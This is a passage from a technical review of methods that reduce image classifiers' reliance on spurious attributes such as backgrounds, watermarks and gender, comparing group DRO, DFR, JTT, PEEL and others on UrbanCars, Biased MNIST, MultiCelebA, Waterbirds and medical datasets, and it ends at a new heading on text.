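At the training proportions, the network's accuracy was 97.6%. It fell by 15.3 points when only the background was reversed, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. The loss from reversing both is much larger than the sum of the other two, 26.5 points. One would expect this from the additive rule for linear classifiers, because evidence from the car can outweigh one misleading attribute more easily than two.

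Worst-group accuracy on this dataset mostly measures performance when both attributes are reversed, and it can improve even as a method becomes more dependent on one of them. Li and colleagues therefore report the three losses separately.

### Labels for only one attribute

Most natural datasets have labels for only some attributes, if any. To imitate this, Li and colleagues gave several methods the labels for the background, the object or both. One method, domain-independent training, fits a separate final classifier for each attribute value or combination of values. The table shows their results converted to accuracies, in per cent.

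| Method | Labels used | Background reversed | Object reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Both | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| SUBG | Both | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| SUBG | Background | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| SUBG | Object | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| DFR | Both | 79.0 | 82.8 | 44.5 |
| DFR | Background | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
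| DFR | Object | 78.3 | 88.8 | 32.5 |
| Domain-independent | Both | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| Domain-independent | Background | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Domain-independent | Object | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |

With labels for one attribute, every method became more robust to that attribute and less robust to the other. The most extreme case was SUBG, which discards examples until the labelled groups are equal in size. When it used the object labels, the loss from a reversed background grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. (The 15.4 comes from standard training with the stopping point chosen by the same object labels.)

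Accuracy with both attributes reversed still stayed above that of standard training in every row. This matches Alavi's theory, in which controlling one attribute can't hurt the worst group but can hurt a group where that attribute supported the correct label. SUBG with object labels scored almost the same whether the background alone or both attributes were reversed, so the object had almost stopped affecting its predictions.

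Lost support probably explains only part of SUBG's decline. Balancing the object leaves only 800 of the 8,000 training pictures. About 40 of those have a reversed background, compared with 400 in the full set, so the network has far fewer pictures from which to learn that the background can be misleading. Balancing both attributes leaves 80 pictures, which explains why SUBG's accuracy at the training proportions fell to 71.1%.

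### Which attribute the network learns first

Li and colleagues also tracked standard training epoch by epoch. On validation pictures in which car, background and object were unrelated, they counted how often the network's prediction matched each of the three. A match rate of 50% means a feature has no influence. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background in 82.6% of pictures, the object in 60.6% and the car in 55.2%. After two epochs, they matched the background and the object in about 71% each, and the car in 63.4%.

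This switch matters for methods that look for exceptions among an early model's errors, because training that model for one more epoch changed which shortcut they reduced. JTT gives extra weight to those errors. With a one-epoch reference model, it cut the loss from a reversed background from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the loss from a reversed object from 11.2 to 13.3. With a two-epoch reference model, the background loss was 23.3 points and the object loss was 5.3. EIIL uses the reference model to divide the data into environments. With the second epoch, its background loss also rose, from 4.2 to 21.5 points, and its object loss fell from 24.7 to 6.8.

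Adding a second deliberately biased network to LfF, in the hope that each network would pick up a different attribute, did not solve the problem. The loss with both attributes reversed was 71.2 points, slightly more than with standard training.

The background may come first because it fills more of the picture, but this is uncertain. *GRIT* measured how far pictures move in CLIP's feature space when the background or the object is swapped. With equal numbers of each swap, object swaps accounted for only about 21% of the total squared movement. CLIP is a different network from the one Li and colleagues trained, so this is only weak evidence.

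### UrbanCars results in 2026

In 2026, Alavi rebuilt the dataset with the original generator and ran old and new methods on it with a ResNet-50. The 2026 worst-group figures are lower than the figures for both attributes reversed because the worst-group figures are also split by the two car types. The table therefore includes both measures, in per cent.

| Method | Both reversed, 2023 | Both reversed, 2026 | Worst group, 2026 |
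|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 28.4 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| EIIL, one-epoch reference | 50.6 | 42.1 | 25.1 |
| JTT, one-epoch reference | 55.8 | 75.7 | 71.2 |
| Group DRO | 75.2 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| DFR | 44.5 | 90.6 | 86.9 |
| Exact edits (Last Layer Ensemble in 2023, PEEL in 2026) | 90.8 | 97.8 | 94.1 |
| Generated edits | – | – | 72.0 |

DFR changed most between the two studies, which refitted its last layer on different data. The 2023 version used a balanced subset of the training set. That subset has 80 pictures, because only ten training pictures of each car type have both attributes reversed, and the network had already trained on all 80. Alavi used balanced subsets of the validation set, which has 1,000 pictures the network had not trained on, including 250 with both attributes reversed.

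The different data probably explain most of the gap. Between the two studies, accuracy with both attributes reversed rose by about nine points for standard training and for group DRO, but by 46 points for DFR. Other methods that refit only the last layer also did well in Alavi's experiments. Refitting that layer on exactly edited training pictures gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, and ShortcutProbe, which uses held-out pictures with class labels but no group labels, reached 88.5%. The features learned by standard training must therefore have contained enough information about the cars to reach these accuracies.

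A shortage of pictures alone would not explain DFR's poor result in 2023, because SUBG trained a whole network on an equally small balanced set and reached 64.8% with both attributes reversed. DFR probably also did worse because it reused pictures the network had already been trained on. The network may separate the classes of those pictures by memorised details, in which case retraining the last layer on them does little to reduce its reliance on the background. Neither study varied the number of pictures separately from whether the network had already seen them.

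Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, also obtained a good result for DFR with a small balanced set. They trained a ResNet-18 from random initial weights and measured 73.0% for standard training, 82.2% for group DRO and 87.1% for DFR. Their score is the average accuracy over the minority groups, so it can't be compared directly with worst-group accuracy.

The deep attention reweighting (DAR) paper traces DFR's remaining errors to the averaging of each feature over all positions in the picture, which many image networks do just before the last layer. If a feature responds to both a car and the cow beside it, averaging combines the two responses into one number, so the last layer can't reduce the cow's contribution without also reducing the car's. DAR learns which positions to emphasise before the averaging. It raised the UrbanCars score from 87.1% to 89.7%.

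To test this explanation, Chew and Wang used images showing a digit next to an object, with the object as the core feature. They replaced one part at a time and measured how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the combined effect after standard training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% after DAR. When the attribute was the colour of the core feature, so that both occupied the same position, DAR did about as well as DFR.

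DFR's success in 2026 still depends on data that would be expensive to obtain outside a constructed benchmark. At the proportions in the training data, finding 250 pictures with both attributes reversed would require labeling about 100,000 pictures for both attributes.

PEEL needed no such pictures, but exact edits gave it another advantage. Alavi stored the car, object and background as separate layers, so the edits could change one without altering the others, using the same process that made the test pictures. When a diffusion model made the edits instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0% over three complete runs, ranging from 64.8% to 76.8%. In the first run, the edits that removed a suspected attribute repainted everything around the car, so they varied the neighbouring object only incidentally.

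The comparison is also limited for the older methods, because Alavi did not search for the best settings for each one. JTT still showed the old trade-off. It lost only 1.2 points when the background was reversed, compared with 8.3 for standard training, but it lost 16.4 points when the object was reversed, compared with 10.1.

### Seven attributes in Biased MNIST

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, planted seven attributes at once. Each image in their Biased MNIST dataset is a grid of three by three cells. One cell contains a handwritten digit, which is the label, and other cells contain distracting shapes. The attributes are:

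- the colour of the background,
- the colour of the digit,
- the position of the digit in the grid,
- the type and the colour of the distracting shapes,
- the pattern and the colour of a texture.

Each attribute has ten possible values, and for each digit, one of them is typical. In training, an attribute takes the digit's typical value 70% of the time and otherwise one of the other nine. In the test set, it takes each value equally often. The correlations are much weaker than in UrbanCars, and only 8% of training images follow all seven. A small convolutional network still reached only 42.0% accuracy after standard training, compared with 10% for random guessing.

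Shrestha and colleagues then gave five methods labels for one attribute, then two, and so on up to seven, starting with distractor shape, which standard training had relied on most. Three of the methods were upweighting, group DRO, and IRM with groups as environments. The fourth, RUBi, concentrates training on examples that a model given only the attributes can't predict. The fifth, "learning not to learn" (LNL), penalises features from which a second network can recover the attributes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

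| Attributes labelled | Groups | Upweighting | Group DRO | RUBi | LNL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 21.5 | 25.2 | 34.5 | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 16.1 | 17.4 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 12.6 | 18.4 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 100,000 | 30.1 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 1 million | 38.8 | 21.9 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 28.4 |
| 6 | 10 million | 43.2 | 19.7 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 24.8 |
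| 7 | 100 million | 44.0 | 16.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 21.8 |

The methods mostly did worse when given more information about the attributes. RUBi and LNL fell to chance level, which suggests that their training failed completely. Shrestha and colleagues say all five methods did worse than standard training, but upweighting with six or seven attributes and LNL with one did slightly better than standard training's 42.0%.

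Upweighting may have recovered because most groups became very small. If a digit has 6,000 training images, about 490 of them would follow all seven correlations and share one group. A group that deviates on two particular attributes would contain only about one image, and images that deviate on three or more would nearly always be alone in their groups. Upweighting by group size then gives most images similar weights, so it resembles standard training with less emphasis on the images that follow every correlation.

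The choice of settings may have contributed to the poor results. Shrestha and colleagues tuned the methods with only the distractor shape labelled, ran each setting once, and chose a weak penalty on large parameters for every method. Upweighting and group DRO usually need a strong penalty, but the search included stronger penalties and they did not help on this dataset.

A further experiment labelled each attribute in turn and left the other six unlabelled. It measured the gap in accuracy between images with the typical value of an attribute and all other images. For nearly every attribute, the gap was larger when the methods did not have its labels. With labels for the digit's colour, for instance, upweighting reduced the gap for that colour from 35.9 to 3.8 points, but the gap for the background colour rose slightly, from 31.2 to 32.5. Accuracy on images with an unusual background colour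 fell from 39.1% to 16.1%.

Unlike the UrbanCars results, RUBi with labels for the background colour controlled that attribute without a clear increase in reliance on another. It reduced the gap for the background colour to 4.2 points and left the gap for the digit's colour at 34.2, while overall accuracy rose from 42.0% to 47.9%.

The digit's position was as strongly correlated with the label as the other attributes were, but unlike theirs, its gap was small whether or not the methods had position labels. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that ordinary convolutional networks have trouble using position. When they added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the gaps for position grew from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points. An attribute's effect therefore depends on the network's architecture as well as on its correlation with the label.

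### Four attributes in pictures of cats and dogs

Alavi tested the additive rule in deep networks on small photographs of cats and dogs. The four planted attributes were a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, and each agreed with the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi trained a ResNet-18 from scratch for each of the 16 possible choices of attributes to control, with five runs per choice, and tested every network on all 16 combinations of reversed attributes. The edits were exact, and every training image received them.

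The training set has 4,000 images of each animal. At these rates, about 108 of the 8,000 images have exactly two reversed attributes and about four have exactly three. The expected number with all four reversed is 0.05, so that group is almost certainly empty.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.0 |
| JTT | 0.2 |
| Group DRO | 34.4 |
| DFR | 43.6 |
| All four attributes edited | 70.9 |
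| PEEL | 71.3 |

Standard training correctly classified 99.2% of images like those in the training set. Each of the 16 test groups contains both cats and dogs, so random guessing would score 50% in every group. Group DRO and DFR still scored below that in their worst groups. The 70.9% achieved with all attributes edited is close to the limit of the task, because the animals alone allow an accuracy of only about 73%.

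The coverage results agreed with the theory in most respects. Alavi measured an attribute's salience by how much it changed the network's score. This change averaged 5.27 for attributes the edits did not control and 0.10 for those they did. The worst group's margin rose in all 32 possible cases of adding one attribute to the controlled set.

Tracking the 16 groups through these 32 steps gives 512 changes in accuracy. Of these, 72.5% were statistically significant, and 97.6% of the significant ones went in the predicted direction. When the newly controlled attribute had been supporting the correct label and some uncontrolled attribute was still reversed, accuracy dropped by an average of 32.7 points.

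One prediction was wrong. Once the edits control all the attributes that are reversed in a group, controlling another should not affect that group, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last attribute was controlled. The rule assumes that the network identifies the animal correctly, and many of these cats and dogs are hard to tell apart. On images where the network misidentified the animal, the remaining attributes had been leading it to the correct label.

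The linear theory also predicts that accuracy collapses once the share of bad edits, which change the animal but keep the label, passes a threshold. In the networks, with all four attributes controlled, worst-group accuracy instead declined gradually, from 73.3% without bad edits to 54.7% when 30% of edits were bad. Training until the network fitted every example was expected to make bad edits more harmful, but it clearly did so only with one set of three controlled attributes. With that set, making 2% of edits bad lowered worst-group accuracy from 27.4% to 15.5%, compared with a fall from 20.5% to 17.1% under regularised training.

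PEEL, which has to find the attributes itself, found all four in every run, almost exactly in order of salience. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.8% without the audit for bad edits. When Alavi kept the features from standard training and refitted only the last layer on edited images, worst-group accuracy was 19.0%. The same procedure reached 89.1% on UrbanCars with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Alavi concludes that the network trained from scratch never learned to represent the animals. Training from scratch can't be the only cause, since the networks of Chew and Wang also started from random weights and gained from last-layer retraining. Having four easy attributes and a difficult core feature probably made the problem worse.

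### Eight attributes

In a follow-up, Alavi planted eight attributes in the same images and controlled only four of them. The network did not learn to ignore the other four as well. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points in groups where only those four were reversed. Of these 15 groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved, as the additive rule predicts when supporting attributes are removed.

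With eight attributes, it was also harder to detect that the network was using any of them. A test that counted changed predictions detected none of them in three of five runs. PEEL's test, which measures changes in the score, detected all eight. Retraining with the corresponding edits gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.2%, while controlling all eight from the start gave 68.6%.

### Two attributes in bird photographs

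Alavi's watermarked version of Waterbirds is a more realistic test because the birds and backgrounds come from real photographs and the network is a pretrained ResNet-50. After standard training, the measured salience was 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for the groups that Alavi reports for each choice of edits.

| Attributes controlled | Only background reversed | Only watermark reversed | Worst group |
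|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | – | 93.5 | 93.4 |
| Watermark | 86.2 | – | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.2 |

Controlling either attribute greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered it on pictures where only the other attribute was reversed. These losses were 3.8 and 5.7 points, small compared with those on UrbanCars. Across all changes in coverage and all groups, 12 of 16 accuracies moved consistently by at least one point, all in the predicted direction. A CLIP network also showed the predicted pattern, whether Alavi retrained all of it or only the last layer.

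The theory overestimated how many bad edits the network would tolerate. Before the experiment, Alavi predicted a limit of 10% with the background controlled and 50% with both attributes controlled. With the background controlled, a rate of only 5% reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi had assumed equally common classes, but waterbirds make up 21% of the pictures. Correcting for this lowers the predicted limits to 3% and 21%, which fit the results well. Since Alavi derived the correction after seeing the failure, it still needs a test on new data.

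When both attributes were controlled and 10% of edits were bad, PEEL's penalty for giving an edited picture a different prediction also lowered worst-group accuracy, from 96.9% to 85.9%.

Methods that use group labels did better here than on the cats and dogs, with worst-group accuracies of 89.6% for DFR, 85.6% for group DRO and 83.1% for JTT. In the three runs with full details, JTT raised accuracy from 91.7% to 96.7% when only the background was reversed, but lowered it from 97.3% to 86.6% when only the watermark was reversed. Choosing edits at random from all the available types, including irrelevant and harmful ones, gave 76.3%, so the choice of edits mattered.

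The version of PEEL that finds attributes from the network's mistakes reached 98.0% with exact edits and 78.9% with generated ones. In one run it found the watermark only in the second round, after controlling the background. The watermark was particularly hard to edit with generative tools. In a trial of three image editors, none added or removed it in more than 9% of attempts.

### Spawrious and Multi-Color MNIST

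Spawrious consists of dog pictures made by an image generator, and its planted attribute is the location, such as a desert, jungle or beach. In its one-to-one version, each breed mostly appears in one location. In the many-to-many version, each breed appears equally often in two training locations and then in different ones at test time. Alavi used the hard variant of both and measured these average accuracies, in per cent:

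| Method | One-to-one | Many-to-many |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79.6 | 61.3 |
| JTT | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 65.5 |
| DFR | 87.6 | 72.2 |
| Generated edits | 89.1 | 75.2 |

On Spawrious, generated edits matched or beat the methods with group labels, although they had trailed DFR and group DRO on UrbanCars. Spawrious is easier for them because its only planted attribute is the background, which image editors can repaint fairly well. Worst-group accuracy was still low in the many-to-many version, at 46.5% with generated edits and 44.1% with DFR. In one run on this version, two of the four edits the procedure kept concerned whether the dog was running or standing, so the gain may not come only from controlling the background.

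Chew and Wang measured much higher accuracies on Spawrious in their own setup, from 89.2% for standard training to 98.8% for subsampling. These accuracies leave so little room for improvement that they barely distinguish the stronger methods.

On Multi-Color MNIST, LfF corrected the reliance on only one of the two colours. But on Biased MNIST it had the highest accuracy of all the methods, 56.6% compared with 42.0% for standard training, and it narrowed the accuracy gaps for six of the seven attributes.

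The strength of the correlations may explain the difference. In Multi-Color MNIST, one colour is reliable enough for the biased network to rely on it alone. When seven attributes each predict the correct class only 70% of the time, the network does better by combining them. Its errors are then mostly images in which several attributes predict the wrong class, and giving those images more weight weakens several correlations together.

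## Comparisons on photographs and text with naturally occurring attributes

Researchers who work with ordinary photographs and sentences can choose which examples to include but can't set their attributes. They can score a model only on attributes that someone has recorded. Most comparisons use one attribute per dataset, but a few use several.

### MultiCelebA

The faces in MultiCelebA are real, although Kim and colleagues discarded images from CelebA to strengthen the correlations. The label is whether a person has high or low cheekbones. In the training set, most people with high cheekbones are young women, and most with low cheekbones are old men. Of the training images, 90.8% follow both correlations, 4.5% break only the age correlation, 4.5% break only the gender correlation, and 0.22% (about 150 images) break both.

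The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs of a ResNet-18. The last column is from a test that adds a third attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open. Training used no labels for this attribute, and only 0.07% of training images break all three correlations.

| Method | Neither reversed | Age reversed | Gender reversed | Both reversed | Both and mouth reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
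| Standard training | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 | 11.1 |
| JTT | 76.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 51.9 | – |
| LfF | 79.8 | 71.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| DFR | 91.3 | 83.6 | 46.7 | 28.5 | 26.2 |
| Group DRO | 81.2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| LISA | 82.8 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 63.1 |
| SUBG | 77.1 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 78.0 | 65.8 |
| Upweighting | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 63.4 |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 70.0 |

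Standard training lost 9.0 points when age was reversed, 40.0 when gender was reversed, and 79.2 when both were. As on UrbanCars, the drop from reversing both was much larger than the sum of the separate drops.

All the methods with group labels except DFR scored roughly the same in all four groups, so gender and age no longer had much influence. However, accuracy on data with the training proportions fell from 97.0% to between 80% and 85%. Cheekbones alone are probably enough for about that accuracy, with gender and age accounting for the rest.

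Upweighting, the simplest of these methods, beat group DRO by 4.1 points with both attributes reversed and trailed Kim and colleagues' method by 3.9. Its standard deviation across the three runs was 3.6 points, so the order of these methods is uncertain.

LfF, which uses no group labels, removed the influence of gender but not that of age. Reversing gender no longer lowered its accuracy, but reversing age still lowered it by eight or nine points. This would be expected if the deliberately biased network relied mainly on gender, the stronger shortcut.

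Bender and colleagues argue that DFR degrades sharply when several correlations split the data into smaller groups. DFR's 28.5% here fits that argument, but SUBG did far better with an equally small balanced set, as it did on UrbanCars, so small groups alone don't explain the result.

When the mouth was reversed as well, the methods that had balanced gender and age lost another 12 to 15 points. They still scored at least 50 points higher than standard training, which is consistent with Alavi's result that partial coverage helps the worst case. Testing whether these methods had come to rely more on the mouth would require results for images where only the mouth is misleading. The mouth may also be hard to separate from the label, because a smile often opens the mouth and lifts the cheeks.

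### One model scored under several attributes

Another approach is to train a model once and score it several times, splitting the test set by a different attribute each time. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, did this for seven attributes in CelebA, with blond hair as the label. They gave only gender labels to group DRO and DFR. Their method, PruSC, uses no group labels. It clusters the training images by a trained network's features, on the assumption that images with the same attribute fall close together. It then keeps about half of the network's weights, chosen so that images of one class have similar features across clusters, and fine-tunes the smaller network.

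Each attribute forms four groups with hair colour. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the four, in per cent.

| Attribute scored | Standard training | Group DRO, gender labels | DFR, gender labels | PruSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.2 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Beard | 37.5 | 85.9 | 78.1 | 89.6 |
| Heavy makeup | 79.6 | 89.4 | 83.1 | 88.9 |
| Lipstick | 79.4 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 88.7 |
| Age | 87.5 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
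| Pale skin | 83.5 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 88.7 |
| Big nose | 85.8 | 89.2 | 82.8 | 89.4 |

Gender labels also helped with beards, makeup and lipstick, because these attributes are closely related to gender. In UrbanCars, where the attributes are independent of each other within each class, controlling one left the model more susceptible to the other. Partial labels can therefore be more useful for natural attributes that occur together than experiments with independent attributes suggest.

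Age was an exception, because group DRO and PruSC lowered its worst-group accuracy, although Le and colleagues write that both methods raised it for every attribute. The decline came from older people who aren't blond. Standard training classified them with 90.9% accuracy, and the three correction methods with 79% to 85%. One possible reason is that grey hair looks like blond hair, and the original network had used signs of gender to tell them apart.

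Some of these groups are small. The test set has 64 blond people with beards, so one image changes that group's accuracy by 1.6 points. Scoring one attribute at a time can also miss failures on combinations of attributes, such as older men without beards.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, applied the same approach to speech. CREMA-D contains 7,442 recordings of 91 actors, each labelled with one of six emotions. The paper scores each model by sex, race (in two categories), age in halves, age in quarters, and sex and race together. Without using group labels, its method, CHORD, uses several pretrained networks to find recordings that look unusual for their class, checks them against the features of the model being corrected, and refits that model's last layer with more weight on them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

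| Method | Sex | Race | Age, halves | Age, quarters | Sex and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.0 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 59.5 |
| Group DRO, labels for the attribute scored | 59.4 | 57.9 | 64.2 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Group DRO, race labels only | 55.6 | 57.9 | 60.5 | 53.5 | 48.4 |
| CHORD | 66.7 | 69.6 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 64.9 |

CHORD improved on standard training under all five definitions. Group DRO did worse than standard training on sex, race and the two together, even though it had labels for exactly those groups. This is weak evidence against group DRO, because Li, Liu and colleagues ran it once per attribute without tuning, and it usually needs careful regularisation.

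The group DRO model with race labels scored 57.9% in its worst group when speakers were grouped by race, and 48.4% when they were grouped by both race and sex. A low score does not necessarily mean that the model relied on a shortcut, since some emotions may be harder to recognise in some voices.

### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

Most papers still report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA with a single attribute, which is background for Waterbirds and gender for CelebA. The table compares ResNet-50 results from four papers, in per cent. For each competing method, Li, Liu and colleagues used the better of the published result and the one they obtained themselves.

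| Dataset and method | Kim and colleagues | Le and colleagues | Alavi | Li, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 63.7 | 74.9 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| Waterbirds, JTT | 83.8 | – | 80.6 | 86.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 89.9 | 87.0 | 86.3 | 91.4 |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 90.2 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, standard training | 47.8 | 49.7 | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| CelebA, JTT | 81.5 | – | 49.8 | 81.1 |
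| CelebA, group DRO | 88.9 | 88.7 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| CelebA, DFR | 80.7 | 88.3 | 89.9 | 88.3 |

The best results have changed little in recent years. Group DRO reached 86.7% on CelebA in 2019, and CHORD reached 89.1% in 2026. Differences in procedure can matter more than differences between methods. JTT scored about 81% on CelebA in two of the papers but 49.8% in Alavi's comparison, which used the same optimiser for every method and did not search for JTT's best settings. DFR's lowest score, 80.7%, came from refitting the last layer on training images.

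Idrissi and colleagues found that simple balancing works about as well as more complicated methods on such benchmarks. The MultiCelebA results extend this finding to two attributes, since upweighting and SUBG both did better than group DRO on images with both attributes reversed.

A method's rank on data with one undesired attribute only partly predicts its rank on data with several. Kim and colleagues report results for the same nine methods on MultiCelebA, Waterbirds and CelebA. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.80 between CelebA and MultiCelebA with both attributes reversed, but only 0.47 between Waterbirds and MultiCelebA. Much of this agreement comes from two methods, since their own ranked first and standard training last on all three datasets. Without those two, the correlations fall to 0.57 and −0.14. DFR ranked second on Waterbirds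 but eighth on MultiCelebA. The remaining seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, and CelebA has an advantage as a predictor because MultiCelebA uses the same photographs.

Alavi found more stable rankings. DFR ranked above group DRO, JTT and standard training, in that order, on Waterbirds (one attribute), watermarked Waterbirds and UrbanCars (two each), and the cats and dogs (four). The size of the gains varied much more. DFR's worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds but 43.6% on the cats and dogs, where JTT barely improved on standard training.

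### The advantage of balanced validation data

Idrissi and colleagues showed that a method that trains without group labels can still benefit greatly from them if researchers choose its settings using validation data with group labels. Papers do not always make this clear. Le and colleagues point to one paper that lists a method as annotation-free in its tables but acknowledges in its limitations section that the method uses a validation set with group labels.

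On Waterbirds, the validation images give an advantage even when their group labels aren't used, because the set was built so that each bird type appears equally often on land and water. Le and colleagues refitted a network's last layer on training images with equal numbers from each class and measured a worst-group accuracy of 75.5%, about the same as standard training. They cite a published result of 92.6% for refitting on class-balanced validation images. Neither version uses group labels directly.

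On Waterbirds, CHORD's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% and PruSC's was 82.5%. The balanced validation set may explain much of this difference, because CHORD refits its classifier on that set, while PruSC uses only training images. On CelebA, where the validation set is not balanced in this way, CHORD scored 89.1% and PruSC scored 89.7%.

A useful validation set is much harder to collect when there are several attributes. At the proportions in MultiCelebA, 10,000 validation images would include about 22 with gender and age reversed, and about seven with the mouth reversed as well. A single image would change a method's accuracy by about five points on the first group and 14 points on the second.

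### Small datasets and medical images

Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on small datasets, which are typical in medicine. In most of their datasets, each rare group accounted for only eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and then applied every method to the same trained network.

Three of the datasets had naturally occurring attributes. In CelebA, the label is whether a person has blond hair and the attribute is gender. In Camelyon17, the label is whether a tissue slide shows breast cancer metastases and the attribute is the hospital, whose slides have a characteristic colour. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with the follicle's size as the attribute. In the "symmetric" versions, 98% of the images in each class have the attribute value correlated with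 that class. In the "asymmetric" versions, 98% of the images in one class share an attribute value, while the other class is evenly split. Follicles keeps its natural proportions and has about 1,500 images.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate which direction in the network's features corresponds to the attribute. P-ClArC removes differences along that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Every method uses correct group labels except CFKD, which needs none.

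| Method | Blond hair, symmetric | Blond hair, asymmetric | Camelyon17, symmetric | Camelyon17, asymmetric | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 38.2 | 40.6 | 9.2 | 42.1 | 48.1 |
| DFR | 35.8 | 41.8 | 23.0 | 60.5 | 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 39.4 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 75.6 | 66.7 |
| P-ClArC | 38.8 | 55.8 | 62.6 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 55.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 | 54.9 | 66.7 |
| CFKD | 52.1 | 67.9 | 45.9 | 36.2 | 66.7 |

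No method was best throughout. Delzer and Bender consider CFKD the most consistent because it had the highest average accuracy over the four groups in six of the nine versions of their datasets (the nine include those with planted attributes). However, it lowered worst-group accuracy on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data. CFKD also relied on a model trained on balanced data to judge its edits, and such a model would rarely be available in practice. Bender is one of CFKD's developers.

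DFR and group DRO, which perform best in many larger comparisons, hardly improved the blond hair classifier. DFR had only 32 images for refitting the last layer, and the network already classified all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero. On Follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR achieved the highest worst-group accuracy.

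Two validation images per rare group are too few to choose reliably between models. If one model classifies 80% of a rare group correctly and another 50%, the better model scores higher on two random images only 56% of the time. It ties 33% of the time and scores lower 11% of the time.

Delzer and Bender also tested whether software could supply the group labels. SpRAy, a method for detecting shortcuts, clusters heat maps of the image regions that influenced a classifier's decisions. It worked well on synthetic squares, where the attribute was background brightness, but could not identify gender in the blond hair data, where it often grouped images by background colour. On Camelyon17, it picked out a black bar that appeared in a few slides, all from one class. A small sample can therefore contain chance correlations with unintended attributes, which can keep a detection method from finding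 the intended one.

In another medical comparison, on a larger dataset, Le and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC archive, in which nearly half of the benign cases but none of the malignant ones show coloured patches stuck to the skin. To test the missing group, they digitally added patches to images of malignant lesions. Worst-group accuracy was 34.4% for standard training and 75.1% for PruSC, which was trained without such images. DFR reached 77.7% and group DRO 59.0%, but both needed artificial examples of the missing group in training.

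Li, Liu and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, and group DRO, which uses group labels, raised it to 74.5%. Average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6% with CHORD and to 78.9% with group DRO. Each of these medical comparisons measured accuracy using only one division of the images into groups, so the gains may not extend to other attributes of the same images.

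### Generated edits on faces and birds

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.1% to 94.0% when Alavi used the original bird masks to replace backgrounds exactly, but only to 80.0% when an image generator made the edits. The generator damaged the object in at most 0.3% of accepted edits, so the main problem was that many edits left the type of background unchanged.

On CelebA, generated edits did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for standard training and 43.5% for a control that retrained the last layer without edits. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The search for shortcuts correctly identified gender, but in the first run the audit rejected the edit that changed it, leaving an edit for beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two runs no edits remained, so the procedure returned the original model. The result therefore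 reflects a lack of usable edits more than harm from training on them.

Gender is harder to edit than a background because it affects the whole face and has no clear outline to cut along. In the study by Delzer and Bender, CFKD still raised worst-group accuracy for blond hair by 14 points in the symmetric version and 27 in the asymmetric one, using generated edits of faces. CFKD had a more reliable judge than Alavi's automatic audit, and it could edit any attribute to try to change the classifier's prediction. Methods that don't edit images can also work without group labels. In Alavi's comparison, ShortcutProbe reached 82.4% on CelebA with only class labels for the validation images.

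### Edits and rare examples in text

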